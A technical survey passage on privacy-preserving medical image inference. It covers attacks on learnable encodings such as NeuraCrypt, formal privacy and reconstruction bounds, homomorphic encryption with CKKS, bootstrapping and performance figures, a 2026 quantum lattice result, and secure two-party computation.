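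The designers replied that this was only a warm-up challenge. Their main challenge, which remained unsolved, gives the attacker the encoded films and other hospitals' X-rays, but not the originals. They asked why someone who already had all the originals would bother to attack. This is a fair point about the cloud firm in the running example, and Carlini and colleagues concede that they have no attack that works without originals. But they object that patients can get copies of their own films, and estimate that about 60 films matched to their encodings would be enough to determine the whole secret network. They add that a hospital can't take back a dataset after publishing it, so an attack discovered ten years later would still expose today's patients.

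The two groups also disagree about theory. Carlini and colleagues prove that any encoder meeting the NeuraCrypt ideal must already contain the knowledge the learner is supposed to learn. Someone able to run such an encoder could build a nearly perfect classifier from two labelled films. They present this as ruling out approximations too, but the theorem as stated covers only encoders that perfectly hide everything except the label. The designers are therefore right that no proof rules out neural-network encoders in general.

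A later scheme for X-rays, *Syfer* (2022), combines random layers with layers trained to defeat an attacker. Given 10,000 X-rays and 10,000 encodings, the attackers in its tests needed an average of 8,411 guesses to find a correct pair, compared with about 10,000 for blind guessing. This is a much better result than NeuraCrypt's, but testing against particular attackers does not prove that the encoding is private.

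### Guarantees for typical images

Xiao, Suh and Devadas (2024), in *Formal Privacy Proof of Data Encoding*, prove a negative and a positive result. The negative result is that no non-trivial encoding that permits effective learning can offer cryptographic security in the worst case. Such security must hold even for the images most convenient to an attacker, however unusual they are. The theorem does not rule out encodings that protect typical images well.

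The positive result comes from Xiao and colleagues, who start from familiar scrambling methods that had no formal guarantees, such as multiplying the data by a secret matrix, mixing samples and shuffling. They add random noise and calculate how much the encoded data can leak. For both data reconstruction and membership inference, they report a much better balance between usefulness and provable privacy than earlier ways of accounting for leakage gave.

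Their yardstick is PAC Privacy, short for "probably approximately correct", which goes back to *PAC Privacy* (2022). Xiao and Devadas (2025), in *PAC Privacy and Black Box Privatization*, explain it through three choices:

- The data come at random from some distribution, such as films drawn from the hospital's archive.
- The attacker knows that distribution and the whole encoding method, and has unlimited computing power. Only the random draws are secret.
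- The data's owner decides what counts as a successful attack, such as naming the patient or rebuilding the film to within a certain error.

The guarantee then limits how often any such attacker can succeed. A hospital might require that nobody can pick the right patient from a list of 1,000 more than 1% of the time. The limit cannot be lower than the success rate of guessing.

To choose the noise, the owner runs the encoding on many sample images and measures how much the outputs vary. Directions in which they vary a lot need more noise. The main practical advantage is that the owner doesn't have to work out the worst case mathematically, which is usually infeasible for a neural network. More samples allow less noise for the same guarantee.

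The guarantee is an average over the random draw, so a patient with a rare implant could be much easier to identify than the ceiling suggests. The guarantee also depends on noise, which the encrypted ViT of Kiya and colleagues does not add.

### Limits on rebuilding the picture

A simpler question is how close any reconstruction can get to the original. Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, answer it for encoders that add Gaussian noise. The attacker knows everything about the encoder except the noise, and the average squared error per pixel is at least

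$$\frac{1}{F + P}.$$

$F$ comes from Fisher information and is large when a small change in a pixel changes the encoding by much more than the noise does. $P$ measures how much the attacker knows about such images in advance. More noise lowers $F$ and raises the minimum error, but if $P$ is large, the attacker can make a good guess without looking at the encoding.

Maeng and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a network whose early layers run on the client's machine and send a noisy result to the server. Accuracy was 92.70% without protection, 91.35% with $1/F$ set to 10, and 84.27% with $1/F$ set to 100. Reaching the two protected accuracies required changing the network and its training, since adding the noise alone reduced accuracy to 22.11% and 12.94%, respectively. Training a new model on encoded images was harder, with accuracies between 70% and 82%.

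These are strong settings. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who guesses mid-grey for every pixel has a squared error of at most 0.25, so a $1/F$ of 10 means the encoding adds little to what the attacker could guess. But the bound is an average, and some images may be easier to rebuild. It also doesn't cover an attacker who wants one fact about the patient instead of the picture. Finally, $P$ has to be estimated for real photographs, and when Maeng and colleagues estimated it with very little smoothing of the images, an attack got an error below the supposed minimum.

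*Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (Hwang, Li and Maeng, 2026) tightens the bound by treating each direction in the data (a particular combination of pixel values) separately. Suppose an encoder has two directions with Fisher information 1 and 100, and the attacker has no prior knowledge. The older formula uses their average, 50.5, and gives a minimum error of about 0.02. But the attacker can recover the second direction precisely and the first only poorly. The new bound averages their minimum errors, 0.01 and 1, which gives $(1 + 0.01)/2 \approx 0.5$, some 25 times higher.

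The new approach also works for encoders without noise, as long as they discard some information. Hwang and colleagues tested it on images of random grey values with a standard deviation of 0.2. For an encoder that keeps half of the directions, their formula gives a minimum squared error of 0.02, half of what an attacker would get by always guessing the average. The best possible attack on these images had exactly this error. On MNIST (small handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, no attack beat the bounds, but the bounds were often loose, especially for deeper networks. If the encoder discards no direction, the bound is zero.

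Results for larger images are less encouraging. *Guarantees of confidentiality via Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins bounds* uses a related method and limits the added noise so that accuracy barely drops. Its bounds were almost strong enough to be useful for small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not for standard ImageNet networks. *Decoy* (2026) bounds the worst-case error without adding noise, but only for an idealised Gaussian encoding.

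### How far the results reach block-wise encryption

An attacker can win the game with two X-rays against block-wise encryption that uses one fixed permutation or orthogonal matrix, because a dark film and a bright film still differ measurably after encryption. Showing this doesn't require the theorems, which matter more for a future scheme that removes such differences.

How they apply depends on who trains the model and on what.

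| Result | Provider trains on encrypted images | Owner encrypts a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Only against someone who can run the encoder, key included | Outside the theorems, because no learner trains on encoded images |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2021 | Also against someone without the key who can get chosen images encrypted | Outside, for the same reason |
| Xiao and colleagues, impossibility | Rules out cryptographic security in the worst case | Not directly covered |
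| Hwang and colleagues | With a fixed, known key, guarantees no reconstruction error | The same |

The general 2020 theorem applies only to models that work on ordinary images, whereas a ViT trained on scrambled images needs scrambled queries. The stronger theorems require accuracy only on encoded images, but they assume the attacker can run the encoder, which a secret key prevents. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues observed that the same attacks work on keyed schemes if the attacker can get other images encrypted under the key, but they considered this straightforward and didn't write out the proof. A cloud firm that receives only scrambled films has no such access, and none of their theorems shows that the firm can tell the films apart.

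The scheme of Hirose and colleagues, in which the client draws a new pixel key for every image, is the closest fit. All the clients and the model creator hold the block key, and anyone can draw a pixel key, so each key holder can run the whole encoder. The single-task theorem assumes a yes-or-no task with equally many images in each class. For such a task, any of these key holders is the kind of attacker Carlini and colleagues describe. If a model then classifies scrambled images accurately, the key holder can tell apart some films with the same label, unless a nearly perfect classifier is attainable.

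When the owner encrypts a finished model, semantic security against the provider fails because the provider can read the labels. The provider could also tell two pneumonia films apart if it knew that the model gets one right and the other wrong. The method of Nagamori and colleagues falls between the two columns because the provider trains on scrambled images but starts from a model that the creator has already fitted to the key. The 2021 definitions don't describe a learner that starts from such a model.

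The reconstruction bounds don't show that block-wise encryption is private. They assume that the attacker knows the encoder, which here includes the key. Because the matrix is invertible, anyone with the key can undo the scrambling exactly, so the minimum error should be zero. That doesn't mean an attacker without the key can recover the image. Neither set of bounds covers fresh pixel keys, because their randomness comes from shuffling instead of Gaussian noise.

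In a reply that Carlini and colleagues reprint, the NeuraCrypt team says that knowing what the images and encoders typically look like was enough to break linear encodings, even without original images matched to their encoded versions. This deserves more attention from designers of encrypted ViTs, because multiplying each block by a secret matrix is a linear encoding. The team's experiments predate the encrypted ViTs and so didn't test them, but the attacker described closely resembles a cloud firm with a public collection of X-rays.

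### Why homomorphic encryption escapes

Homomorphic encryption can be semantically secure even though it also transforms each image once and lets a server compute a diagnosis from the result. The distinguishing attacks above don't work against it because they depend on reading a model's answer. With homomorphic encryption, the answer, such as whether a film shows pneumonia, is another ciphertext that only the holder of the secret key can decrypt.

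Carlini and colleagues give another reason why a readable result is a privacy risk. Suppose two hospitals each send an encoded dataset, and a server can train a readable model on both without further help. The server can then repeatedly replace the second hospital's data with its own and retrain, and each new model may reveal more about the first hospital's patients. The server can't do this alone if only the key holder can decrypt the results.

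The key holder has to be careful about sharing decrypted results. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling*, a 2026 paper, describes a known weakness in CKKS, a widely used scheme for approximate arithmetic. Someone who sees both the encrypted and the decrypted results of a computation can recover the secret key. A hospital that sends its decrypted diagnoses back to the provider would need to add extra noise to prevent this.

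## What does homomorphic encryption protect, and at what cost?

Homomorphic encryption hides both an X-ray and its diagnosis from the server, but it is slow. In a November 2026 test, a small neural network on a specialised chip took about ten seconds to classify one encrypted 32-by-32-pixel image.

### The exchange

In the usual two-party setup, where the server owns the model and runs it, the exchange goes as follows:

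1. The client generates a secret key, which it keeps, and a set of evaluation keys, which it sends to the server. The evaluation keys allow certain calculations on ciphertexts but not decryption.
2. The client finds out how to arrange the pixel values. Ran, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *FEnc²*, have the client send only the size and number of its images and the name of the model. The server replies with a map from pixels to positions in the ciphertexts.
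3. The client arranges the pixel values, encrypts them and sends the ciphertexts.
4. The server runs the whole network by adding and multiplying ciphertexts. Its own weights are ordinary, unencrypted numbers.
5. The server sends back an encrypted score for each class. The client decrypts the scores and takes the class with the highest one as the label.

Zeng and colleagues call this non-interactive because the client and server each need to send only one message. The client's computer does no work while the server computes.

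### A small layer on encrypted numbers

The tiny patch from the earlier encrypted ViT example has pixel values 3 and 1 and weights 2 and 5. With homomorphic encryption, the server has to compute $2 \times 3 + 5 \times 1 = 11$ without learning the pixel values or the result.

A simple version of the encryption uses a secret number $s$, a large modulus $q$ and a scaling factor $\Delta$. All results are remainders after division by $q$. To encrypt a value $m$, the client picks a random number $a$ and a small random error $e$, and sends the pair $(a, b)$, where

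$$b = as + \Delta m + e \pmod q.$$

The product $as$ makes $b$ look random to anyone who lacks $s$. The client can subtract $as$, which leaves $\Delta m + e$. Dividing by $\Delta$ and rounding then removes the error.

For a layer that computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the server multiplies each ciphertext by its weight and adds the results:

$$(a, b) = (w_1a_1 + w_2a_2,\; w_1b_1 + w_2b_2).$$

When the client subtracts $as$ from this $b$, what remains is

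$$\Delta(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2) + (w_1e_1 + w_2e_2),$$

which is the scaled answer plus a somewhat larger error.

With $q = 1000$, $\Delta = 20$ and $s = 7$, the numbers might be:

| Step | First value | Second value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's pixel value | 3 | 1 | |
| Random number and error | $a_1 = 123$, $e_1 = 1$ | $a_2 = 45$, $e_2 = -1$ | |
| Ciphertext | (123, 922) | (45, 334) | |
| Server applies the weights 2 and 5 | (246, 844) | (225, 670) | (471, 514) |
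| Client decrypts | | | $514 - 471 \times 7 = -2783$, or 217 modulo 1000 |

The client divides 217 by 20, gets 10.85 and rounds it to 11.

Anyone could break this toy version by trying every $s$ below 1000. Real schemes use a secret with hundreds or thousands of parts and a far larger modulus.

Layers usually also add a constant. Shah, Virani and Srivastava (2026), in *Homomorphic Encryptions for Privacy Preserving Vision*, explain that when the server knows the numbers, it scales up a constant before adding it but does not need to scale a weight before multiplying by it.

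### Noise and bootstrapping

The errors in the example started at 1 and $-1$, and the layer turned them into $-3$. Rounding still works as long as the error stays below half of $\Delta$, which is 10 here. Each further layer multiplies the error, so a deep enough network would push it past this limit and the client would decrypt a wrong answer.

CKKS, the scheme behind most of the recent systems, keeps numbers in range by dividing the ciphertext by its scaling factor after a multiplication. Each division uses up part of the modulus, so a fresh ciphertext allows only a fixed number of multiplications in a row, called levels. A 20-layer network needs many more levels than one ciphertext has.

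Bootstrapping, which Gentry introduced in 2009, gives a ciphertext usable levels again after they run out. Decryption is itself a calculation, so the server can carry it out in encrypted form, using an encrypted copy of the secret key. The output is a new ciphertext that contains the same value, which the server never sees.

Bootstrapping is slow. *NPUFHE* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one full bootstrap took 294.83 seconds on a single processor core and 0.95 seconds on an Ascend 910B4, a chip built for AI work. Its encrypted ResNet-20 needs 19 bootstraps per image. Bootstrapping also uses up some levels itself. In one part of the network tested in *Pacifo* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), a bootstrap takes about four seconds and raises the number of available levels from one to four.

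### Many values in one ciphertext

The toy scheme encrypts one number at a time, which would be impractical for an image. A CKKS ciphertext consists of two polynomials with $N$ coefficients each and holds up to $N/2$ values in positions called slots. With $N = 65{,}536$, there are 32,768 slots, and one addition or multiplication acts on all of them at once.

*Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy, 2026) uses the slots to process many images together. One colour channel of a CIFAR-10 picture has $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ values, so one ciphertext can hold the red channels of 32 pictures, a second the green and a third the blue. Applying a weight to the red ciphertext applies it to all 32 pictures, with the same amount of computation as for one.

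Values in different slots of a ciphertext can't interact directly. A convolution combines each pixel with its neighbours, so the server has to shift, or rotate, the whole ciphertext until the neighbours line up. A 3-by-3 filter needs eight shifted copies. Ran and colleagues timed one rotation at 4.8 milliseconds on a graphics card, compared with 0.15 milliseconds for a fast operation like addition. They also found that rotations took about 70% of an earlier system's running time on ImageNet-sized pictures.

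Networks also shrink each image as they process it. Halving the width and height leaves three-quarters of the ciphertext's slots empty, but the server would do as much work on it as on a full one. Njungle and colleagues therefore run the first part of the network four times, each time on different images, and merge the results into one full ciphertext. ResNet-20 shrinks its input twice, so the number of images per ciphertext rises from 32 to 128 and then to 512.

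Larger pictures cause the opposite problem, because a single channel of a 224-by-224 picture has 50,176 values, more than the 32,768 slots in a ciphertext. Ran and colleagues cut the picture into blocks and spread neighbouring pixels over different ciphertexts, which removes many of the rotations. They also repack the ciphertexts whenever the network reduces the amount of data. In one network, MobileNet, this filled all the slots, whereas the best earlier method they tested filled an eighth of them.

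### Replacing ReLU

A typical convolutional network applies ReLU between its linear layers. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The server can't do this directly because encryption hides which numbers are negative. Additions and multiplications can only produce polynomials, so CKKS systems use a polynomial that approximates ReLU over a limited range.

Li and colleagues use the simplest useful kind, for inputs between $-1$ and 1:

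$$\text{ReLU}(x) \approx 0.4950x^2 + 0.5x + 0.0656$$

At $x = 1$ this gives 1.0606 instead of 1, and at $x = 0$ it gives 0.0656 instead of 0. Outside the range it quickly becomes useless, giving about 6 instead of 3 at $x = 3$. The designers therefore have to measure how large the inputs get on ordinary images and scale them to fit. An unusual film could still produce values outside the range, and the server couldn't tell.

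A higher-degree polynomial gives a closer fit but uses more levels, and therefore more bootstrapping. The quadratic uses two levels, whereas Ke and colleagues' degree-59 polynomial uses seven, including the final rescaling.

The other option is to train the network with a smoother function from the start. Elkhatib, Sekmen and Hasan (2025), in *PRISM*, fitted degree-4 polynomials to three common functions for inputs between $-7$ and 7. The largest error was 0.331 for ReLU, 0.18 for Swish and 0.067 for Softplus, which looks like ReLU with a rounded corner.

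A different scheme, TFHE, can look up the exact value of ReLU in an encrypted table. But Zeng and colleagues note that TFHE is much less efficient because it holds only one value per ciphertext.

These approximations reduce accuracy only slightly. The encrypted ResNet-20 of Ke and colleagues scored 92.21% on CIFAR-10, against 92.41% for the plain network. In their tests, encrypted class scores differed from the reference values by at most about 0.012, which could change the prediction only when two classes were nearly tied. Njungle and colleagues measured a drop from 92.8% to 92.2% on 1,024 images, or about six images. Their deeper ResNet-34 lost more accuracy on CIFAR-100, falling from 76.5% to 74.4%.

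The choice of network reduces accuracy more than the encryption does. The ViT in the block-wise tests reached 99% on CIFAR-10, while the plain ResNet-20 reaches about 92%. Running a transformer under homomorphic encryption is possible but much harder. Magri, Marsh and Gebheim write in *Meeting in the Middle* (2026) that even a modest transformer involves millions of operations that are extremely computationally demanding with standard settings.

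### What each side learns

The server receives and returns ciphertexts. If the encryption is semantically secure, the server learns nothing about the image or the label, even if it keeps every ciphertext and analyzes them for years with today's methods. It does learn how many images the client sends, their dimensions and which model the client requests.

Each client has its own key, and neither the model owner nor other clients need a copy. The cloud firm and the diagnostics company therefore could not see a client's X-ray even if they pooled everything they have. This is a large improvement on the encrypted ViT, where the diagnostics company could unscramble any X-ray it obtained.

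The client doesn't receive the weights, but they are usually stored unencrypted on the server. That is fine if the diagnostics company runs its own machines, but if it rents them, the cloud provider can copy the model. Njungle and colleagues mention encrypting the weights as a possible extension but don't test it. Doing so would slow classification, because multiplying two ciphertexts takes much longer than multiplying a ciphertext by a known number. The company would also have to decide who gets the key to the encrypted weights.

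The client usually decrypts a score for every class, so model extraction through repeated queries is still possible.

Nothing in the exchange shows that the answer is correct. Njungle and colleagues assume a semi-honest server and exclude timing, power-consumption and denial-of-service attacks. Li and colleagues defend the same assumption by arguing that a server gains nothing from deviating because the inference would fail, but a server could secretly run a model that needed less computation and still return plausible scores. A hospital could check by sending some films with known diagnoses, but that would catch only a server that was often wrong.

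### From CryptoNets to ten seconds

CryptoNets, which Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2016, was the first practical demonstration. Zeng and colleagues report that, for a batch of 4,096 handwritten digits from MNIST, the network takes 250 seconds to run, the client takes about 48 seconds to encrypt and decrypt the data, and the client and server exchange about 370 MB. That is only 0.06 seconds of server time per digit, but no results are available until the whole batch is finished.

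Latency is how long a client waits, and amortised time is that wait divided by the number of images in the batch. A hospital screening thousands of old films overnight can judge a system by its amortised time, but a doctor with one urgent film needs to know the latency.

CryptoNets was a shallow network that avoided bootstrapping. The usual test since then has been ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, one image at a time. Li and colleagues list the earlier runs:

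- J.-W. Lee and colleagues (2022) needed 10,602 seconds, almost three hours, with 64 processor threads.
- E. Lee and colleagues (2022) brought this down to 2,271 seconds on a single thread.
- Kim and Guyot (2023) needed 368 seconds with four threads, although Njungle and colleagues credit them with 255.
- Rovida and Leporati (2024) concentrated on memory, and their program needs only about 15 GB. It runs in around five minutes on a laptop, and took 426.5 seconds with eight threads on the kind of server processor Li and colleagues use.

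The runs used different machines, so the list shows the general trend better than it shows the merit of any one method. All four runs scored between 90% and 92%.

The 2026 results are as follows. Every row is for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

| System | Hardware | Images at once | Wait for the answer | Amortised time per image | Accuracy, plain → encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ke and colleagues | One processor core | 1 | 810.70 s | the same | 92.41% → 92.21% |
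| Ke and colleagues | One Ascend 910B4 | 1 | 9.87 s | the same | 92.41% → 92.21% |
| Njungle and colleagues | 32 processor cores | 16 | 442 s | 27.6 s | 92.8% → 92.2% |
| Njungle and colleagues | 32 processor cores | 256 | 2,140 s | 8.36 s | 92.8% → 92.2% |
| Njungle and colleagues | 32 processor cores | 512 | 4,540 s | 8.86 s | 92.8% → 92.2% |
| Li and colleagues, last three of nine blocks encrypted | 8 processor threads | 1 | 135.1 s | the same | 92.58% → 92.58% |
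| Li and colleagues, last block encrypted | 8 processor threads | 1 | 16.9 s | the same | 88.14% → 88.19% |

The system of Ke and colleagues returns a result in 9.87 seconds but needs a special chip. The system of Njungle and colleagues runs on an ordinary server with 256 GB of memory. Its reported time of 8.36 seconds per image is an average over a batch, and the client waits 36 minutes for the whole batch, or an hour and a quarter for a batch of 512 images.

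The batched times are also uncertain. Njungle and colleagues list a second, longer time for every batch, such as 7,989 seconds for 256 images. They call it the total batch processing time, but their introduction to the results suggests that it may be the time spent on bootstrapping. Bootstrapping time summed across parallel threads could exceed the elapsed time. If the longer figure is the elapsed time, the amortised time for a batch of 256 is about 31 seconds per image instead of 8.

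In both of Li and colleagues' results, the client runs most of the network itself before encrypting anything, so inference is not fully encrypted. Their claimed speedups over earlier work come largely from this change.

The method is already fast on easier tasks. Ke and colleagues ran a small three-layer network on MNIST in batches of eight digits, taking an amortised 0.02 seconds per digit with no loss of accuracy. A whole batch takes about 0.16 seconds, compared with 250 seconds for CryptoNets, though CryptoNets used a far larger batch and hardware ten years older.

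Homomorphic encryption also increases memory use and data traffic. Njungle and colleagues needed 99 GB of memory for the batch of 512. In one setting tested by Ke and colleagues, the evaluation keys for rotations alone took up 21 GB, until they found a way to halve that. An encrypted CIFAR-10 query is several megabytes, while the original image is three kilobytes. Li and colleagues report sending about 10.5 MB to the server and receiving 1 MB back for the 135-second version.

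### Pictures larger than a thumbnail

A 224-by-224 image, the usual size for a ViT, has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. Ran and colleagues tested two standard networks on encrypted images of this size. On a graphics card with 48 GB of memory, ResNet-18 took 240 seconds at a batch size of 16, and bootstrapping added 191 seconds. An earlier method, which they adapted for comparison, took 1,168 seconds at the same batch size.

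The reported times on a processor with 256 GB of memory are 442 seconds for ResNet-18 and 328 seconds for MobileNet. These are probably averages per image. The memory reported for ResNet-18 is 1.51 GB, which also looks like an average per image, since at most 16 images fitted into 256 GB. If the time is an average too, the ResNet-18 batch of 16 images took about two hours.

Wei and colleagues give a much more optimistic figure of about one minute to classify a picture with ResNet-50, a larger network than ResNet-18. But at least two of the four papers they cite for it describe joint protocols, in which the client and server exchange messages throughout the calculation. The figure is therefore not good evidence about fully homomorphic inference, where the server does the whole calculation alone.

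For the hospital, a fully encrypted reading of a chest X-ray at 224 by 224 pixels would therefore take minutes on good hardware, and longer at a resolution where small nodules are visible. An unencrypted ViT takes a few thousandths of a second. Several minutes might be acceptable for a second opinion, but it is unclear whether the hospital would pay to occupy a large server for that long.

None of these tests involved a working service. According to Magri and colleagues, production systems for private inference rely mainly on trusted hardware, and general-purpose homomorphic encryption is still impractical for neural networks. They have a stake in this claim because their paper argues for designing the network and the encryption together, but the times above support it for images larger than a thumbnail.

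The paper's proposal relies on the fact that a network performs the same operations on every image, so engineers can work out in advance where the noise will build up and schedule as few bootstraps as possible. The paper also suggests searching for wide, shallow networks, because depth uses up levels. Both ideas are plausible, but the paper tests only one small component.

### What the security rests on

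In the toy scheme, every ciphertext is an equation that contains the secret $s$. Without the small errors in these equations, an attacker who knew enough messages could find $s$ with school algebra, even if $s$ had thousands of parts. Finding $s$ from many equations with small errors is called the learning with errors (LWE) problem, and nobody knows a feasible way to solve it at the sizes used in practice, even with a quantum computer. Mathematicians study LWE as a question about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

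Plain LWE is bulky because every equation needs its own long list of random numbers. Ring-LWE replaces these lists with polynomials, each of which covers many equations. This makes ciphertexts smaller and calculations faster, and lets CKKS pack thousands of values together. Zeng and colleagues note that the three most widely used schemes for private inference, BFV, BGV and CKKS, all rely on Ring-LWE. But the polynomials also give the problem extra algebraic structure, which an attacker might be able to exploit.

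Designers choose the polynomial size and the modulus so that the best known attack would take a target number of steps, usually about $2^{128}$. A larger security margin makes computation slower. When Li and colleagues raised the security level from 128 to 256 bits, run time rose from 135.1 to 256.5 seconds.

### The quantum result of November 2026

In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released several mathematical results about lattices, including a quantum algorithm for problems with this kind of structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, had seen them two weeks earlier. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the algorithm applies to some versions of Ring-LWE and of Module-LWE, a related problem that combines several polynomials. For a fixed number of polynomials of degree $n$, its running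 time is

$$n^{O(\log n)}.$$

This grows faster than any fixed power of $n$ but far more slowly than the exponential time cryptographers had expected an attack to need.

The result concerns what happens as $n$ becomes very large. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks so far have treated structured lattices like any others. The new algorithm uses the structure, but this helps only at extremely large degrees.

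CIRG's main conclusion is that the new algorithm is vastly slower against ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards meant to withstand quantum computers, than attacks that were already infeasible. Both standards keep $n$ at 256 and gain strength by adding more polynomials. CIRG estimates that breaking even their smallest versions would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. Anthropic reported no faster attack for ordinary computers and none on unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

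CIRG nevertheless expects the attack to improve soon, but says it is unclear whether the improvements will make practical systems easier to break. It advises organisations to continue moving to the new standards, use the highest security level that is practical for them and make it easy to replace one scheme with another. It also mentions separate recent attacks on structured lattices that work on ordinary computers and run in slightly less than exponential time.

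CIRG does not discuss homomorphic encryption. CKKS also relies on Ring-LWE, but its parameters differ from those of the American standards, so a hospital cannot use CIRG's reassuring estimates for those standards to judge how secure its encrypted X-rays are.

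## What changes when the client does part of the computation?

Under homomorphic encryption, the server runs the whole network on ciphertexts while the client's computer sits idle. If the client does part of the computation, the wait can fall from minutes to seconds, or even to a fraction of a second. Where the network is divided determines what the hospital or the model owner gives up in return.

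The table shows who can read what when everyone follows the protocol. Features are the numbers a network computes between the pixels and the label. An encoder is the large first part of a network, which turns pixels into features. "Server" means the model owner's machine.

| | Joint computation on shares | Split inference | Encoder on the client, encrypted predictor | Encoder on a trusted edge device, encrypted last layer |
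|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query image | Client | Client, but the provider can often rebuild much of it | Client | Client and edge operator |
| Features | Nobody | Client and provider | Client | Edge operator |
| Label | Client | Client and provider | Client | Client and edge operator |
| Weights | Server | Client has the first layers, provider has the rest | Encoder is public, server has the predictor | Edge operator has the encoder, cloud provider has the last layer |

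### Computing on shares

In secure two-party computation, the client and server evaluate the network together, layer by layer, and each holds part of every intermediate value. They usually split the values by secret sharing. To share the number 3, using remainders after division by 100, the client might hold 58 and the server 45, because $58 + 45 = 103$, which leaves a remainder of 3. Either share alone is a random number between 0 and 99 and gives no information about the 3.

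Take the earlier patch with the values 3 and 1 and the server's weights 2 and 5. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *OptiPrime*, describe the usual exchange for a linear layer, which here would go as follows:

1. The client holds the shares 58 and 27, and the server holds 45 and 74.
2. The client encrypts its two shares homomorphically and sends them to the server.
3. The server adds its own shares to the ciphertexts, which gives it encryptions of 3 and 1. It applies its weights and gets an encryption of 11.
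4. The server subtracts a random number, say 64, and returns the ciphertext. The client decrypts $11 - 64 = -53$, which is 47 modulo 100.

The client now holds 47 and the server 64. These are shares of 11, which neither side has seen, and they go into the next layer.

Linear layers take little work here because addition and multiplication by a weight can be done on each share separately. If the weights were public, each side could multiply its own shares without encryption. When the weights are secret, each layer needs one exchange. The ciphertext goes through only one multiplication before the client decrypts it, so errors don't build up and the server never has to bootstrap.

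The two sides can't apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to their shares separately. Let 50 to 99 represent negative numbers, so that 64 means $-36$, while 0 to 49 keep their usual values. If each side applied ReLU to its own share, the client would keep 47, the server would replace 64 with 0, and the total would be 47 instead of 11. The sign of the hidden value depends on both shares, so the two sides have to work it out together without revealing their shares to each other.

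Zeng and colleagues describe two common tools for this comparison. With a garbled circuit, one side writes the comparison as a network of logic gates and scrambles it, and the other side evaluates it without learning the inputs. With oblivious transfer, one side offers two messages and the other receives the one it chooses, without the sender learning which. Garbled circuits need few rounds of communication but send a lot of data, while oblivious transfer needs many rounds. Every value needs a separate comparison, so one mid-sized layer with 256 channels of 14 by 14 values needs 50,176 of them.

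In return, the network keeps its exact ReLU instead of using a polynomial approximation. Yu and colleagues' method loses accuracy only from rounding weights and features to 8 bits. On ImageNet, this lowers ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.14% to 75.93% and MobileNetV2's from 71.87% to 69.71%. They call the loss negligible, which is fair for ResNet-50 but less so for MobileNetV2.

### What the conversation costs

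GAZELLE (Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, 2018) used homomorphic encryption for the linear layers and garbled circuits for the rest. According to *PRICE* (Nguyen, Manh and colleagues, 2026), it ran 20 to 30 times faster than earlier approaches. GAZELLE packed values in a way that required many slow rotations, which Cheetah (2022) eliminates from the linear layers by arranging the values differently.

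Another system, Delphi, moved the homomorphic work into a preparation phase before the client has an image. This shortens the wait, but Zeng and colleagues point out that preparation can account for most of the total traffic. Measuring only the phase after the image arrives can therefore greatly understate the computation and traffic a protocol needs.

Published figures for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-sized pictures show how far the costs have fallen:

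| System | Time | Traffic | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrypTFlow2 (2020) | 3,612 s | 371 GB | Zeng and colleagues |
| Cheetah (2022) | 188 s | 1.8 GB | Wei and colleagues |
| Rhombus (2024) | 145 s | 1.2 GB | Wei and colleagues |
| OptiPrime (2026) | 14.6 s | 11% to 59% of Cheetah's across several tests | Yu and colleagues |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the machines and connections differ. The Cheetah and Rhombus times come from fast local networks, and the CrypTFlow2 time comes from a long-distance one. That long-distance connection must have been faster than usual, because 371 GB would take more than two and a half hours to send at 40 megabytes per second, which Zeng and colleagues give as the usual long-distance setting.

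Distance also adds delay, because many of the exchanges must wait for the previous one to finish. Zeng and colleagues give a round trip of 0.3 milliseconds for local tests and 80 milliseconds for long-distance ones. A protocol with 500 exchanges in a row would therefore spend 0.15 seconds waiting on the local network and 40 seconds on the long-distance one. Long-distance figures are the relevant ones for a hospital using a company in another city.

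ReLU used to be the slowest part, but Yu and colleagues find that linear layers now take most of the time. When they added a commercial encryption chip to Cheetah's server, the whole process became only 1.37 times faster, because most of the remaining time was spent sending ciphertexts. Cheetah's ciphertexts are mostly padding. For one layer of ResNet-18, its server returns 256 of them, whereas OptiPrime packs the same results into eight. OptiPrime is up to 5.7 times faster than Cheetah on ordinary processors and up to 4.2 times faster when both have the chip. Its best reported times are 2.9 seconds for ResNet-18 and the 14.6 seconds above, probably measured with the chip and the fast local connection.

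That is fast enough for a doctor with one urgent image. But the hospital's computer has to take part throughout the computation, and the model's weights are unencrypted on the server, as in most homomorphic encryption systems.

### Clients who break the rules

*Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions* (2023) states the usual guarantee for this kind of protocol. The client gets the label, the server gets nothing, and both know the network's architecture. The guarantee assumes both sides are semi-honest. The software used in that paper also relies on a third party to hand out random numbers in advance. The client and server could generate these themselves, but that would add preparation time.

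In some designs, a dishonest client can do much more damage than it could through ordinary querying. In *PrivDNN* (2026), the client runs a model in which only selected neurons are encrypted. The paper acknowledges that a client who departs from the protocol could obtain the whole model in readable form, and proposes keeping some of the weights on the server to prevent this. A dishonest server could also learn part of the client's input by using specially chosen weights. According to the paper, the client should notice because accuracy would collapse, but a hospital that sends one film and doesn't know the diagnosis can't check accuracy.

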